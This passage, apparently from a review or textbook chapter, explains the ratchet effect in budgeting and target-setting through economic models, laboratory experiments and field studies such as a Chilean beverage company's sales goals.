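The sums in these experiments were small. In the first experiment by Douthit and Stevens, a subordinate with an average project could gain at most about $20 by padding, and only one of the 20 rounds counted for payment, so a lie in any one round was worth about a dollar on average. If people will give up only a limited amount of money to feel honest, they may pad more when a larger budget or a promotion is at stake. Evans and colleagues found some evidence against this, since their participants generally did not lie more as the reward for lying grew, but those rewards were also laboratory sums.

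The amount of padding also varies widely between groups of students. In the first experiment by Church and colleagues, managers were 9 percent honest when the assistant shared the slack and knew nothing about the report. In the second experiment, managers in almost the same position were 25 percent honest. The first group were at a different university and played six rounds instead of one. This gap is larger than the effect of sharing the slack, so neither figure is a good estimate of how much a real department head would pad. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because managers are assigned to the rules at random.

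Experience may matter more than age or occupation. The subordinates studied by Douthit and Stevens took less slack in the first two rounds than in later ones, but their slack still settled well below the maximum, which suggests that their restraint was not just confusion about the rules. But among the MBA students studied by Schatzberg and Stevens, people with stronger ethical concerns did not create less slack. The researchers think that participants who kept seeing low targets when they played the manager came to regard them as normal. Someone who has spent ten years in a budget office where everyone pads has had far more time to come to see padding as normal.

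Real managers also face pressures that the experiments removed. They deal with the same superior every year, auditors may check their accounts, and a reputation for padding can damage their careers. These pressures could make them more honest than the anonymous students in the experiments.

On the other hand, managers at work rarely know their costs exactly. A student who sees a cost of 4,743 and reports 6,000 is lying, but a department head who expects to spend between 75 and 90 can justify asking for 90 as prudent. In a 1996 experiment by Christopher Hsee, which Church and colleagues describe, participants imagined appraising a house for a seller who didn't know that the buyer was the participant's fiancé. They were more likely to give a low value when the house differed from a similar one, being better in some ways and worse in others, than when the two were identical. Most budget requests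 leave at least that much room for judgment, so experiments in which the manager knows the exact cost may understate how much people pad at work.

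## What changes when the next allocation depends on present use?

In the experiments described so far, a manager who padded heavily in one round got the same terms in the next. Under ratcheting, the unit has to weigh what it gains this year against what it will lose later because of this year's behaviour.

### A target that follows performance

Weitzman modelled an enterprise that plans over many periods under an explicit rule that adjusts its targets to its results. According to *目標設定とインセンティブの関係* (片岡, 永田 and colleagues, 2021), a Japanese review of research on targets and incentives, the enterprise earns a bonus at a fixed rate on the difference between its performance and its target. Adjusting targets this way weakens the bonus, as a small example shows.

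A plant earns $6 for every unit it makes above its target and loses $6 for every unit below. At the end of each year the superior moves the target halfway towards actual output, so a plant that makes 90 units against a target of 80 gets a new target of 85. The plant discounts the future at 10 percent a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today.

Suppose the plant makes one extra unit this year and then returns to its old output. It earns $6 at once. Next year's target is half a unit higher than it would have been, which costs the plant $3. The difference then halves each year, so the cost falls to $1.50, then 75 cents, and so on. In today's money these costs are $2.73, $1.24, 56 cents and so on, and they add up to $5, so the $6 bonus is worth $1 to the plant.

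To get the general formula, call the bonus *b*, the fraction by which the target moves *λ*, and the discount rate *r*. One extra unit of output raises the target by *λ* after one year, by *λ*(1 − *λ*) after two years, and by *λ*(1 − *λ*)² after three. The present value of the lost bonuses is

*bλ*/(1 + *r*) + *bλ*(1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*)² + *bλ*(1 − *λ*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*). The sum is therefore the first term divided by 1 − (1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*), which equals (*r* + *λ*)/(1 + *r*). This gives a total loss of *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*). Subtracting it from the bonus leaves

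*b* − *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*) = *b* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*).

If *r* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.5, the plant keeps 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, of its bonus. Its later output does not affect this share, because each unit added to the target costs the plant *b* whether it finishes above or below the target.

Suppose the plant can make 80 units with ordinary effort, and each further unit takes more effort than the last. The manager values the extra effort at 30 cents for the 81st unit, 60 cents for the 82nd, and $6 for the 100th. If the target never moved, the manager would make 100 units. When the moving target reduces the real value of the bonus to $1 per unit, the manager stops at 83.

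| Fraction of the gap by which the target moves | Share of the bonus left, *r* = 10% | Share of the bonus left, *r* = 37.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 43% |
| 1 | 9% | 27% |

The incentive falls fastest when the target first starts to respond to performance. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a superior who moves the target by a tenth of the gap between it and actual performance halves the incentive. Going from half of the gap to all of it removes only another 8 percent of the original incentive.

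The rate of 37.5 percent describes a manager who discounts money at 10 percent and has a one in five chance of leaving the job each year. This manager cares less about later targets because a successor may have to meet them. Moving managers between jobs should therefore weaken the ratchet effect. Bhaskar (2013) notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that Ickes and Samuelson explored this remedy in 1987. A manager who retires at the end of the year has no reason to hold back, and neither does a myopic learner, a learning system trained to maximise only the present reward. In the formula, *r* is so large for both that *r*/(*r* + *λ*) is close to 1.

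*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) describes the written rule for setting sales goals at CCU, Chile's largest producer and distributor of beverages. A salesperson's monthly goal is 25 percent of last month's sales, plus 15 percent of sales two months ago, 10 percent of sales three months ago and 50 percent of sales in the same month last year. The weights add up to 100 percent, so selling one more case this month adds one case in total to later goals. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the higher goals would cancel about 95 percent of the reward for the extra case.

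That figure is rough, because commission at CCU depended on the ratio of sales to the goal and stopped rising when sales reached 125 percent of the goal. The salespeople also kept selling under the formula, so they must have had other reasons to work or cared less about later goals than the calculation assumes. But sales did follow the pattern the table predicts, since going from no ratcheting to some had twice the effect of going from average to high ratcheting.

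### Why not pay a bigger bonus?

If the plant keeps only a sixth of its bonus, the superior could pay $36 a unit instead of $6. The plant would then keep $6 a unit and go back to making 100 units. The higher rate adds little to the superior's costs in an ordinary year, because the target catches up with output and the bonus is close to zero at either rate.

However, the plant's income becomes much less steady. If a breakdown leaves it 10 units short, it loses $360 that year instead of $60. Easier targets let it recover $300 of this over the following years, but only if the manager stays and the superior keeps paying $36 per unit. In a similar debate about piece rates in the 1980s, Lazear argued that strong incentives could overcome the ratchet effect without any loss of efficiency, provided that workers did not mind risk. Gibbons then showed, as Bhaskar recounts, that this result relied on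 an unstated long-term commitment by the firm.

A bigger bonus can also backfire if targets rise more easily than they fall. Suppose the superior raises the target by half of any excess but never lowers it. One extra unit this year then adds half a unit to every later target. With a bonus of $6 a unit, the plant earns $6 now but loses $3 in every later year, which is worth $30 today, so it ends up $24 worse off. With a bonus of $36 a unit, it loses six times as much.

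A lasting improvement is still worth making. If the plant finds a way to make one more unit every year, it earns $6 in the first year, $3 in the second, $1.50 in the third, and so on until the target has caught up. In today's money that comes to $11. In a 2002 study of 131 divisions of a multinational company, Leone and Rock found that targets rose more readily than they fell. According to 片岡 and colleagues, they argue that such targets encourage lasting improvements over one-off gains. But these targets also give a manager who gets an unexpected order late in the year a reason to turn it down or delay it.

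### The same calculation for a spending budget

Suppose a department head gets a dollar of credit for every dollar under budget and a dollar of blame for every dollar over, and the superior moves each new budget halfway towards actual spending. If the head saves a dollar this year, the credit comes at once, but next year's budget is 50 cents lower, the one after that 25 cents lower, and so on. Each cut reduces the credit the head can earn that year. The present value of these losses is *λ*/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ* is the share of the gap closed each year and *r* is the discount rate. With *λ* at one half and *r* at 10%, the head loses about 83 cents of later credit for each dollar saved.

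An extra dollar spent now therefore brings back 83 cents in later budgets, so it costs the head only 17 cents. Any purchase the head values at more than 17 cents on the dollar is worth making. If the superior ignored past spending, the head would make only purchases they valued at a dollar or more for each dollar spent.

The loss is larger if the department gets no credit for saving and would always spend more if it could (economists say that its budget binds). If this department leaves a dollar unspent, its next budget is 50 cents lower. It spends all of that smaller budget, so the superior sees no gap to correct and the budget never recovers. The department loses 50 cents every year, which is worth *λ*/*r*, or $5, today, so it would rather waste a dollar now than hand it back.

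Both calculations assume that a larger budget will be worth something to the department in later years. Suppose a department has a budget of 100, needs exactly 80 every year, gets no credit for savings and wants nothing more. If it spends 80, its budget falls to 90, then 85, then 82.5, and never drops below 80. The department always has enough, so it has no reason to spend more than 80 to protect its budget, and the superior's ratcheting produces no ratchet effect.

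Uneven needs can restore the incentive, as in the earlier example of alternating quiet and busy years. The rule also affects when the waste happens. Suppose the department that needs 80 expects a busy year two years from now, when every extra dollar will help, and has no use for extra money until then. A dollar wasted this year adds 50 cents to next year's budget, but if the department then goes back to normal spending, only 25 cents of that is left by the busy year. A dollar wasted next year adds 50 cents to the busy year's budget. If wasting money takes any trouble, the department will do most of it in the year just before the busy one.

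None of this requires the unit to have private information. It would respond the same way to a superior who knew exactly what the plant could make but still applied the rule. 片岡 and colleagues point out that Weitzman takes the pay rule as given, as do later models of targets and bonuses. These models therefore don't explain why anyone would use such a rule. One reason is that a target that never changes goes out of date. Freixas and colleagues cite a proof by Holmström that revising targets is better than fixing them for good, even with the ratchet effect. A superior who cannot see a unit's costs also has a more direct reason to look at its past, which reveals what the unit has been hiding.

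### A department that could pass for a costlier one

Suppose a department's work costs either 60 or 100 a year, with equal probability. The department's head knows which it is, but the superior does not. The work is worth 150 a year to the superior, and the head keeps any money left over. The arrangement lasts two years, but the head can quit after the first. For simplicity, assume money next year is worth as much as money now.

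If there were only one year, the superior would give every department 100 and gain 50 from each. Offering 60 would gain 90 from each department that could accept it, but only half could, so the average gain would be 45. The head of a low-cost department would keep 40 and have no reason to lie about costs, since the budget would be 100 regardless.

With a second year to consider, the head has a reason to lie, because admitting to a need of 60 would set next year's budget at 60. The head would then lose the 40 they could have kept if the department's recorded cost were 100. To get an honest answer now, the superior has to pay for that loss in advance by offering 140 to any head who admits to 60.

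But the head of a high-cost department, who would keep nothing by answering honestly, can also claim to need only 60. This head then takes the 140, spends 100 on the work, keeps the other 40 and quits before the budget of 60 arrives.

Other payments fail for the same reason. A low-cost head will be honest only if saying "60" brings at least 40 more in the first year than saying "100", and a high-cost head only if saying "60" brings no more than saying "100". The superior cannot meet both conditions. Units with different costs therefore behave in the same way and the superior learns nothing from their answers, an outcome economists call pooling. Here the superior pays 100 in both years, knowing that half of the departments need only 60 but not which half.

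### When hiding has a cost of its own

In this example, the low-cost department loses nothing in the first year by hiding its low costs. Freixas and colleagues studied a planner who pays factories a bonus for each unit of output. A productive factory that wants to pass for an unproductive one has to produce less and give up some of its bonus. It will hide its productivity only if it expects to gain more than that in the next period, when the planner will set new terms.

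Productive factories may all hide, all reveal themselves, or split between the two, depending on how much they lose by hiding. They can split because hiding works less well when more of them do it. Suppose that 75 of 100 departments need 60 and the other 25 need 100. A low-cost department that hides gives up a bonus of 20, which high-cost departments cannot earn. If all 75 hid, the superior would know that three quarters of the departments claiming to need 100 needed only 60, and would do better to offer everyone 60, so hiding would gain nothing. If none hid, the superior would believe any department that claimed to need 100, so a low-cost department could gain 40 by hiding and lose only the bonus of 20.

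The outcome falls between these extremes, with about 31 of the 75 hiding. At that point the superior does equally well by offering 60 or 100 to the departments that claim to need 100. If the superior offers 100 half of the time, a department gains 20 on average by hiding, the same amount it loses by doing so.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus. In a worked example from the paper, the cost of hiding grows with the square of the bonus, but the bonus needed to make every productive factory reveal itself can be very high. If one kind of factory is twice as productive as the other, and next year counts for 90 percent as much as this one, the planner has to pay about 1.3 times what an extra unit of output is worth. If that kind is only a quarter more productive, the planner has to pay about 2.1 times as much as the extra unit is worth. The planner therefore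 pays the most to tell factories apart when they are nearly alike, which is also when it gains the least from doing so.

Freixas and colleagues also found that a planner can do best by setting terms so hard that only the productive factories operate in the first period, even when the planner would keep the less productive ones open too if there were only one period. In budgeting, a superior might fund only the departments willing to work for 60 and close the rest for a year, losing their work but learning which departments are cheap.

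### When costs can take any value

Real units vary in efficiency across more than two levels. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) allowed a firm's efficiency to take any value in a range. In their model, a regulator sees the firm's cost but not how hard its manager worked to keep it down. After the first period, the regulator sets new terms, which the firm can accept or refuse. They proved that no first-period scheme can make every firm reveal its efficiency.

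The proof relies on small exaggerations of cost. When a firm passes for one with a higher cost, its loss today grows with the square of the exaggeration, while its gain next year grows only in proportion. Suppose a firm with a cost of 60 could pass for one with a cost of 70, losing 10 today and gaining 9 next year. It would not do so, but it would pass for a firm with a cost of 61, because that would lose it only 0.1 today and gain it 0.9 next year.

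The regulator could stop this by paying 0.9 more for each unit of lower cost. But then a firm with a cost of 61 would gain by straining to look like a firm with a cost of 60. It would collect the extra 0.9, then quit the next year when the regulator set terms that were too tight for it. If it could not quit, it would lose about as much the next year as it had gained, and both firms could be honest. The result therefore depends on the freedom to leave. Laffont and Tirole mention a model by Baron and Besanko in which the firm has to stay and the regulator has to treat it fairly. In that model, the regulator can tell the firms apart.

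When the range of possible costs is narrow, Laffont and Tirole found that the regulator should set almost every firm the same cost target. Only a very complicated scheme might do as well, and even then firms of quite different efficiency would end up at the same cost. They could not prove that a single target is exactly the best policy.

Efficient firms can meet a single target easily, while the least efficient have to work very hard. In one worked example, average effort in the first period is the same as it would be if there were no second period. The harm comes from how the effort is spread, since the last hour of work is much harder for a manager already straining than for one who is coasting. A researcher looking only at average output might conclude that there was no ratchet effect.

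### What a promise would change

Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator who could commit would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what the firm revealed in the first. This commitment removes the ratchet effect. In the example with costs of 60 and 100, the superior would promise a budget of 100 in the second year whatever the head said in the first, so a low-cost head could admit to 60 without losing anything.

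That promise removes the lying but leaves all of the slack. Such a promise is more useful when hiding wastes money. Suppose the superior can see what each department spends, and a low-cost department hides its low costs by spending its spare 40 on things its head values at only 24. The superior could promise a bonus of 25 a year to any head whose department does the work for 60. A low-cost head would accept, and the superior would pay 85 a year instead of 100. A high-cost head would refuse, because the missing 40 would have to come from somewhere else.

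The deal fails without a believable promise. A low-cost head expects the superior to drop the bonus in the second year, once the first year's accounts have shown that 60 is enough, and so would want at least 48 in the first year, 24 for each year of slack given up. But a high-cost head could then pay the missing 40, collect the 48 and quit. The superior therefore goes back to paying 100, and loses 30 over two years on every low-cost department because nobody believes the promise.

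Freixas and colleagues point out that being able to commit in advance never leaves a superior worse off, because the superior could always commit to doing what it would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit. A new planner may not feel bound by an old one's promises. Detailed plans for later years take a lot of work to write, especially if they have to cover everything the planner might learn in the meantime. Some planners may not realise that a promise would help. Bojilov and colleagues think that in practice no firm can eliminate ratcheting completely, since it would have to commit credibly never to use past results.

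A firm can partly replace a formal commitment with a reputation. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, became known for never cutting its piece rates when workers were more productive than expected, an example Bhaskar takes from Milgrom and Roberts. Matějka and colleagues rejected the ratchet effect in *The Ratchet Effect*, and the evidence against it was strongest where long-term commitments were more credible.

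A superior's promise helps only if it limits how the superior uses what it learns about the unit. In Weitzman's model, the superior commits to keep adjusting the target to past performance, and the unit holds back because it believes that commitment.

### What each model needs

The ratchet effect can appear even when neither side starts out knowing more than the other. Bhaskar considers a firm that installs a new machine, where both the firm and the worker must learn how hard the job is. If the worker secretly puts in less effort, output is low and the firm concludes that the job is harder than it is. The worker knows the real reason for the low output, and gains from the easier terms that follow. If the worker instead becomes more pessimistic about the job than the firm, they can quit and lose nothing.

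The firm can discourage slacking with stronger rewards now, but these may lead the worker to overwork. A worker who overworks for a year collects the rewards, makes the firm think the job is easy, and quits when the firm sets harsher terms. Bhaskar shows that the firm then cannot get the worker to choose any level of effort between the lowest and the highest. One solution is to pay the worker enough that quitting would leave them worse off.

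| Model | What the unit knows that the superior does not | What the superior commits to | What would weaken or remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | Nothing, necessarily | A fixed rule for moving the target | A unit that ignores the future, or a smaller response to past results |
| Freixas and colleagues | Whether its productivity is high or low | Terms for the current period only | A promise to ignore what the first period reveals, or a high cost of hiding |
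| Laffont and Tirole | Its exact efficiency, which can take any value in a range | Terms for the current period only | The same promise, or fair treatment of a firm that cannot quit |
| Bhaskar | How hard it has worked | Terms for the current period only | Pay high enough to make quitting costly |

The models with private information also assume that no rival is bidding for the unit. If other employers can see that a worker is productive, a firm that tightens the terms will lose that worker. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects without competition but almost none with it, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

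The ratchet effect also depends on what the hidden information is about. Other employers value a worker's ability, but not the ease of one particular job. Bhaskar cites a result by Kanemoto and MacLeod that the ratchet effect does not arise when the private information is about ability. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm, which may try to look inefficient, with a manager in a model by Holmström who works hard to look able because outside employers are watching.

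A department's head can have reasons both to hide and to reveal that the department could run on a budget of 60. No rival organisation will bid for the department, so the head has reason to keep this secret. But the head may want a better job elsewhere, and a record of running a department on 60 when others need 100 would help to get it. Whether the head hides the spare 40 depends partly on who else can see the accounts.

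## Do people hold back when good results raise their targets?

In 1931 the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published American factory workers' accounts of why they worked below their capacity. At one large tyre plant that paid by the piece, when workers pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, management immediately cut the rate. One worker said they now knew $7 was the most they could earn, and that they could do much more but were careful not to. Charness and colleagues quote this at the start of their paper on competition and the ratchet effect.

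The worker claims that superiors tighten the terms after good results, and that people hold back because they expect this. The two claims need separate evidence.

### How superiors revise targets

Targets usually rise after good years. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, found that targets rose more readily than they fell, the asymmetry described earlier. They also examined how ratcheting affected discretionary accruals, accounting judgments that can move profit from one year to another. A manager with room for such judgments can hide part of a good year's profit without selling any less.

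Many researchers took the asymmetry as a sign of bad incentives, since a manager who can expect a higher target after success but no relief after failure has good reason to avoid success. Indjejikian, Matějka, Merchant and Van der Stede questioned this in 2014, using a survey of pay practices at 666 entities. Van der Stede explains in LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting* that firms commonly lowered strong performers' earnings targets after a miss and were reluctant to raise them after success. Firms did raise weaker performers' targets when the managers met or beat them, but rarely lowered them after a miss.

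Suppose two managers each have a target of 100 and earn 90. The one with a strong record gets a new target of 95, while the other's stays at 100, so only the second faces a ratchet, a target that does not come down after a miss. Van der Stede and his colleagues found no evidence that good performance made later targets harder to achieve. Targets in highly profitable entities were relatively easy and more likely to come down. Van der Stede suspects that these advantages do not last forever, because businesses change and strong performers can become weak ones, but the study could not test this.

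A retail company seems to have used easier targets to keep its best store managers. Grabner, Gruen and colleagues studied its managers at 161 stores in nine European countries from 2011 to 2014. The company ratcheted targets more favourably for high performers, especially in weak economies, where the researchers expected skilled managers to be scarce.

Superiors in the same company also differ in how much they raise targets after good results. At CCU, the Chilean drinks company, Bojilov and colleagues estimated how much each sales supervisor raised goals after good months. If a salesperson's sales rose by 10 percent of the current goal, the average supervisor raised the next goal by about 6 percent. Most supervisors raised it by between 1 and 10 percent. Other superiors look beyond the unit's own record. IESE, a business school, describes research on a travel company with 376 branches, where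 comparing a branch with similar ones could help separate lasting improvements from temporary ones.

### Slowing down near the end of the year

A manager who is ahead of target after nine months has an opportunity to hold back. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that retail store managers with good sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. The company based the next year's target on current sales, and managers who cut back were more likely to beat the next year's target than those who did not.

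This is what the ratchet effect predicts, but a dip in sales can have other causes. Customers who bought early may already have what they need by the final quarter. The dip would still lower the next year's target, and the store would beat that target when sales returned to normal. The link between a weak final quarter and beating the next year's target therefore shows that holding back would benefit managers, but not that they did it on purpose.

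A manager may also relax because this year's bonus is safe. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* studied how retail employees responded when unusual weather made their monthly sales targets harder or easier to reach. Challenging but achievable targets increased their daily sales. A manager who has passed the annual target in September no longer has a challenging one, and might slow down even if the company had promised never to raise the target.

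Daily records from CCU show that salespeople sold less per day as they neared and passed their monthly goal. Bojilov and colleagues used days on which salespeople had reached less than 80 percent of the goal as the baseline. Sales were about 8 percent lower when they had reached between 80 and 90 percent, 18 percent lower just after they had passed the goal, and 27 percent lower once they were more than 20 percent above it. The comparison accounted for differences between salespeople, products, months and days of the month.

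The cap on commission at 125 percent of the goal could explain part of the slowdown near that point. It cannot easily explain why people slowed down before reaching the goal, when extra sales still earned commission. But customers who had stocked up earlier in the month could have contributed to the slowdown at every stage. Bojilov and colleagues also obtained a 2017 company document about union negotiations. In it, union leaders called the goal-setting practices a "brake on sales", and one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals". The union had reason to stress the harm while negotiating, but its complaint fits the sales records.

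Managers may slow down after meeting a target because they fear a higher one next time or because they are relieved to have met this one, and evidence from a bank helps to separate the two. SF Magazine reports a study by Bol and Lill of bank managers who had already met their annual targets. Where trust between manager and supervisor was low, performance fell to 87 percent of the previous quarter's. Where the supervisor trusted the manager and did not raise the target, it rose by 2 percent. Both groups had met their targets, so relief alone cannot explain the difference. However, managers and supervisors who trust each other may differ from other pairs in many ways.

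### Targets that rise but become easier

In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018), Matějka compared targets under the ratchet effect to a wheel that "never goes back down". Six years later, he, Mahlendorf and Schäffer published *The Ratchet Effect*, the main challenge to the idea that ratcheting discourages senior managers. They used a model of performance and targets over time to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

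A rising target can mislead a researcher. For example, a store manager expects to sell 100 units and has a target of 100. A new housing estate opens nearby, the store sells 120, and the manager expects to sell 120 every year from then on. Head office raises the target to 110. The new target is easier to meet than the old one, because it is 10 below what the manager expects to sell, rather than equal to it. But a researcher who sees only the sales and the targets will find that a good year led to a higher target, and may conclude that the manager was penalized for success.

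If head office had raised the target to 130 instead, the manager would have had to sell 10 more than expected. The sales records would again show a good year followed by a higher target, but this time the good year would have made the manager's job harder.

Matějka and his colleagues therefore proposed a test based on how difficult managers think their targets are. If managers find their targets harder after performing well, that is evidence of the ratchet effect. They applied the test to nine annual surveys of senior managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier studies, they found strong evidence that firms raised targets after good performance. But managers found their targets easier after performing well, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for this group.

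This is strong evidence against treating every rise in a target as a punishment, but it is less clear that the managers had no reason to hold back. In the example, head office might always move the target halfway towards actual sales. If the manager sells all 120, the next target is 110. If the manager turns some customers away and sells only 110, the next target is 105. The target becomes easier either way, but easier still if the manager holds back. A test based on average difficulty could miss this incentive unless it can separate the effect of the new houses from that of the manager's effort.

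The incentive to hold back disappears if head office treats good results as a reason to be generous. Suppose it judges a manager who sells 110 to be ordinary and sets the next target at 110, but judges one who sells 120 to be exceptional and sets it at 105. A manager then gets an easier target by selling more. The 2014 survey found that firms do treat strong performers more gently. The result from the later surveys was also stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, as we would expect if managers trusted their firms not to use a good year to justify harder targets.

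The surveys rely on managers' own ratings, and a good year may make a manager more confident about any target. They also cover senior people, who may have more influence over their targets than a salesperson or a pieceworker does. So the result does not show whether the workers at the tyre plant were wrong to hold back.

### When the ratchet itself changes

Researchers can learn more when a company changes how strongly targets respond to results. CCU made such a change in August 2016, when it moved about 320 salespeople, mostly in large cities, to the formula described earlier. Supervisors had previously set their goals as they liked, so the change reduced ratcheting for some salespeople and increased it for others. About half of the salespeople's pay depended on meeting the goals.

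Average sales rose after the reorganisation, but this could have happened for many reasons. So Bojilov and colleagues compared salespeople who had worked for supervisors with different goal-setting habits, which they had estimated from the previous year's goals. If the ratchet had been discouraging effort, sales should have improved most for people who had worked under the harshest supervisors.

Sales did rise, by about 19 percent on average for each standard deviation by which ratcheting fell. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a supervisor who adds 62 percent of an improvement to the next goal and one who adds 28 percent. The researchers estimated that removing supervisors' ratcheting completely would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent. They treat this as an upper bound because they doubt any firm could go that far.

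Several checks support the result. It hardly changed when the researchers allowed for other lasting differences between supervisors, and they found little sign that the company moved people between supervisors because of their sales. The evidence from salespeople who changed supervisors before the reorganisation is weaker. Their sales tended to be lower under supervisors who ratcheted more, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison was less precise because few people moved in any month.

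The size of the response also suggests that people did not look very far ahead. Under a rule like Weitzman's, extra sales eventually feed fully into the goal, whether the supervisor passes on 37 percent of the gap each month or 85 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a salesperson would keep about 2 percent of the reward under the first supervisor and 1 percent under the second. That difference could hardly explain a large change in sales, but salespeople who thought mainly about next month's goal would see a much bigger one.

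In an earlier experiment at the same company, in 2013, Brahm and Poblete raised salespeople's goals for one type of product and lowered them for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more of the product with the lower goal, since the lower goal increased the return to their effort. Those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily sold less of it, a reversal that is hard to explain without the ratchet. The experiment measured how people divided their effort, so it could not show how much total output the company lost.

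Tree planters also reduced their effort, by around 20 percent, in experiments that Bojilov and colleagues attribute to Bellemare and Shearer (2014) and Shearer (2022). The experimenters told some workers that their piece rate would rise if average productivity over a few days fell below a benchmark. They started others at an unusually high rate and told them it would fall if they earned too much. These experiments show that people will hold back when someone tells them clearly how their output will affect their pay. Most managers have to work out the effect for themselves, and may doubt that it will happen.

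Schools provide less direct evidence. Macartney (2016) studied a bonus scheme that based each school's target for student growth partly on its students' earlier scores. Scores fell in a pattern consistent with teachers holding back to keep later targets low, but the data covered whole schools, so they could not show what any individual teacher did. Allen and Lueck (1999) looked for a ratchet effect in farmland contracts and found only limited evidence of one.

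### Hiding talent in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can decide what the superior knows and see exactly what the worker could have produced. In 1991, the accounting researchers Chow, Cooper and Haddad studied pay schemes and ratchets over several periods. Charness and colleagues nevertheless knew of only two earlier experiments on the ratchet effect, which had reached different results.

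Chaudhuri (1998) had principals and agents interact for two periods without telling the principals which of two types each agent was. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, even when an informed principal would use this against them. Principals often failed to exploit what they had learned. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game was too complicated and that participants had no familiar setting to help them understand it.

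Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999) ran an experiment in China with both students and real managers, who played a game described as one between central planners and firm managers. The stakes were high compared with the participants' incomes. The researchers reduced the game to two steps, the manager's first choice of effort and the planner's later choice of terms. They found ratchet effects, although participants took some time to learn how revealing their true capacity could hurt them. The real managers' behaviour suggests that the result is not limited to students.

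Charness and colleagues simplified the problem further. Each of their 159 participants, all students in France, played either a firm that owned a food stand on campus or a talented worker who rented it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce. Workers kept what they earned after paying the rent and the cost of their effort. Firms could see a worker's output but not their talent.

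In the first week the rent was 15. A talented worker earned 35 from high output or 22.5 from low output, so high output was better if only that week counted. The next stage lasted two weeks, and the firm could charge a rent of 30 or 66. Less talented workers would always refuse to pay 66. A talented worker earned 70 at the low rent and 34 at the high one.

A talented worker who chose high output and then faced the high rent would earn 35 + 34 = 69 in total. One who chose low output, passed for a less talented worker and got the low rent would earn 22.5 + 70 = 92.5. If every talented worker did this, the firm would do best to charge everyone the low rent of 30. Only a third of the workers could pay the high rent of 66, so charging it to everyone would bring in an average of just 22 per worker.

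The participants first played five rounds without a second stage. Talented workers in the groups without competition chose high output 93 percent of the time, which shows that they understood the basic payoffs. The participants then played 20 rounds with both stages and were randomly matched with partners each round. The same workers chose high output in the first stage only 38 percent of the time.

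Other groups played with competition. In some, each worker could choose between two firms. In others, each firm could choose between two workers.

| | No competition | Two firms for each worker | Two workers for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented workers' first-stage choices that were high output | 38% | 100% | 88% |
| Firms' offers at the high rent after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms' offers at the high rent after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |

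Without competition, firms usually took advantage of workers who had revealed their talent. At the rents firms actually charged, a talented worker could expect a total payoff of about 88 from choosing low output in the first stage and about 72 from choosing high output. Even so, 4 of the 14 talented workers always chose high output. Most of the others learned to hide their talent, mainly during the first ten rounds.

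When two firms competed for a worker, talented workers completely stopped hiding their talent. A firm that charged the high rent risked losing the worker to the other firm. In 97 percent of cases, a worker who had revealed high talent still received at least one offer at the low rent.

Hiding also became rare when two workers competed for each firm. A worker who produced little in the first stage might lose the stand to the other, so giving up earnings to secure a low rent later was not worthwhile. These workers still paid the high rent, so competition can remove the ratchet effect without making workers better off.

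The stakes were small, since 100 units were worth one euro and a worker who hid successfully gained only about 24 cents per round. But firms had no past promises to keep, and random matching in each round gave them little reason to build a reputation with any one worker. Outside the laboratory, a firm that punishes one good worker may lose the trust of many others.

Cardella and Depew found in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) and a 2018 follow-up article that people also restrict output when they do real work. Participants held back when the experimenters judged them individually. When the experimenters judged only the group's total output, participants held back only if they could communicate with each other, since one person's restraint achieved little if the rest worked at full speed. Holding back also reduced later productivity, because people who did less work learned less from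 practice.

### Why the findings differ

Competition explains some of the differences between the field studies. Bojilov and colleagues point out that CCU faced little competition for its workers, the setting in which Charness and colleagues found hiding. Bojilov and colleagues also suggest that strong competition may explain why Allen and Lueck found so little in farm contracts. The retail company that eased its best managers' targets to retain them behaved like the laboratory firms that had to compete for a worker.

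Experience matters too. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond studied people who had only recently started the job, and found that workers can struggle to reason through incentives that depend on the future. The salespeople at CCU, who had had years to learn how goals worked, adjusted immediately to the new rule. Those with less education responded as much as the others.

The type of long-term commitment also differs. CCU wrote its formula into employment contracts, which discouraged effort because salespeople could be sure that higher sales would raise their later goals. The senior managers in Matějka's surveys seem to have trusted their firms to leave them with achievable targets, so they had less reason to hold back.

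Private information is harder to fit into this account. In the models of Freixas and colleagues and of Laffont and Tirole, it lets a productive unit pass for an unproductive one, so more of it should make the ratchet effect worse. Matějka and his colleagues instead found stronger evidence against the ratchet effect where successful managers had more private information about future performance. Perhaps firms that know less leave these managers with easier targets in return for good results. But the new target will also be easy for a manager who knows that next year will be excellent when their superior does not. That manager may be working at full effort and still have a lot of budgetary slack.

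## Do units spend money to protect next year's budget?

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Incentive Challenges in Public Expenditure Management* (2013) describes the spending side of the ratchet effect as a common problem in government, in which departments spend their whole budgets even when they know the last purchases are worth little. The council asserts this but does not measure it.

Measurement is difficult because most public budgets also expire, and expiry alone could lead a department to empty its budget.

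### Expiry and the baseline

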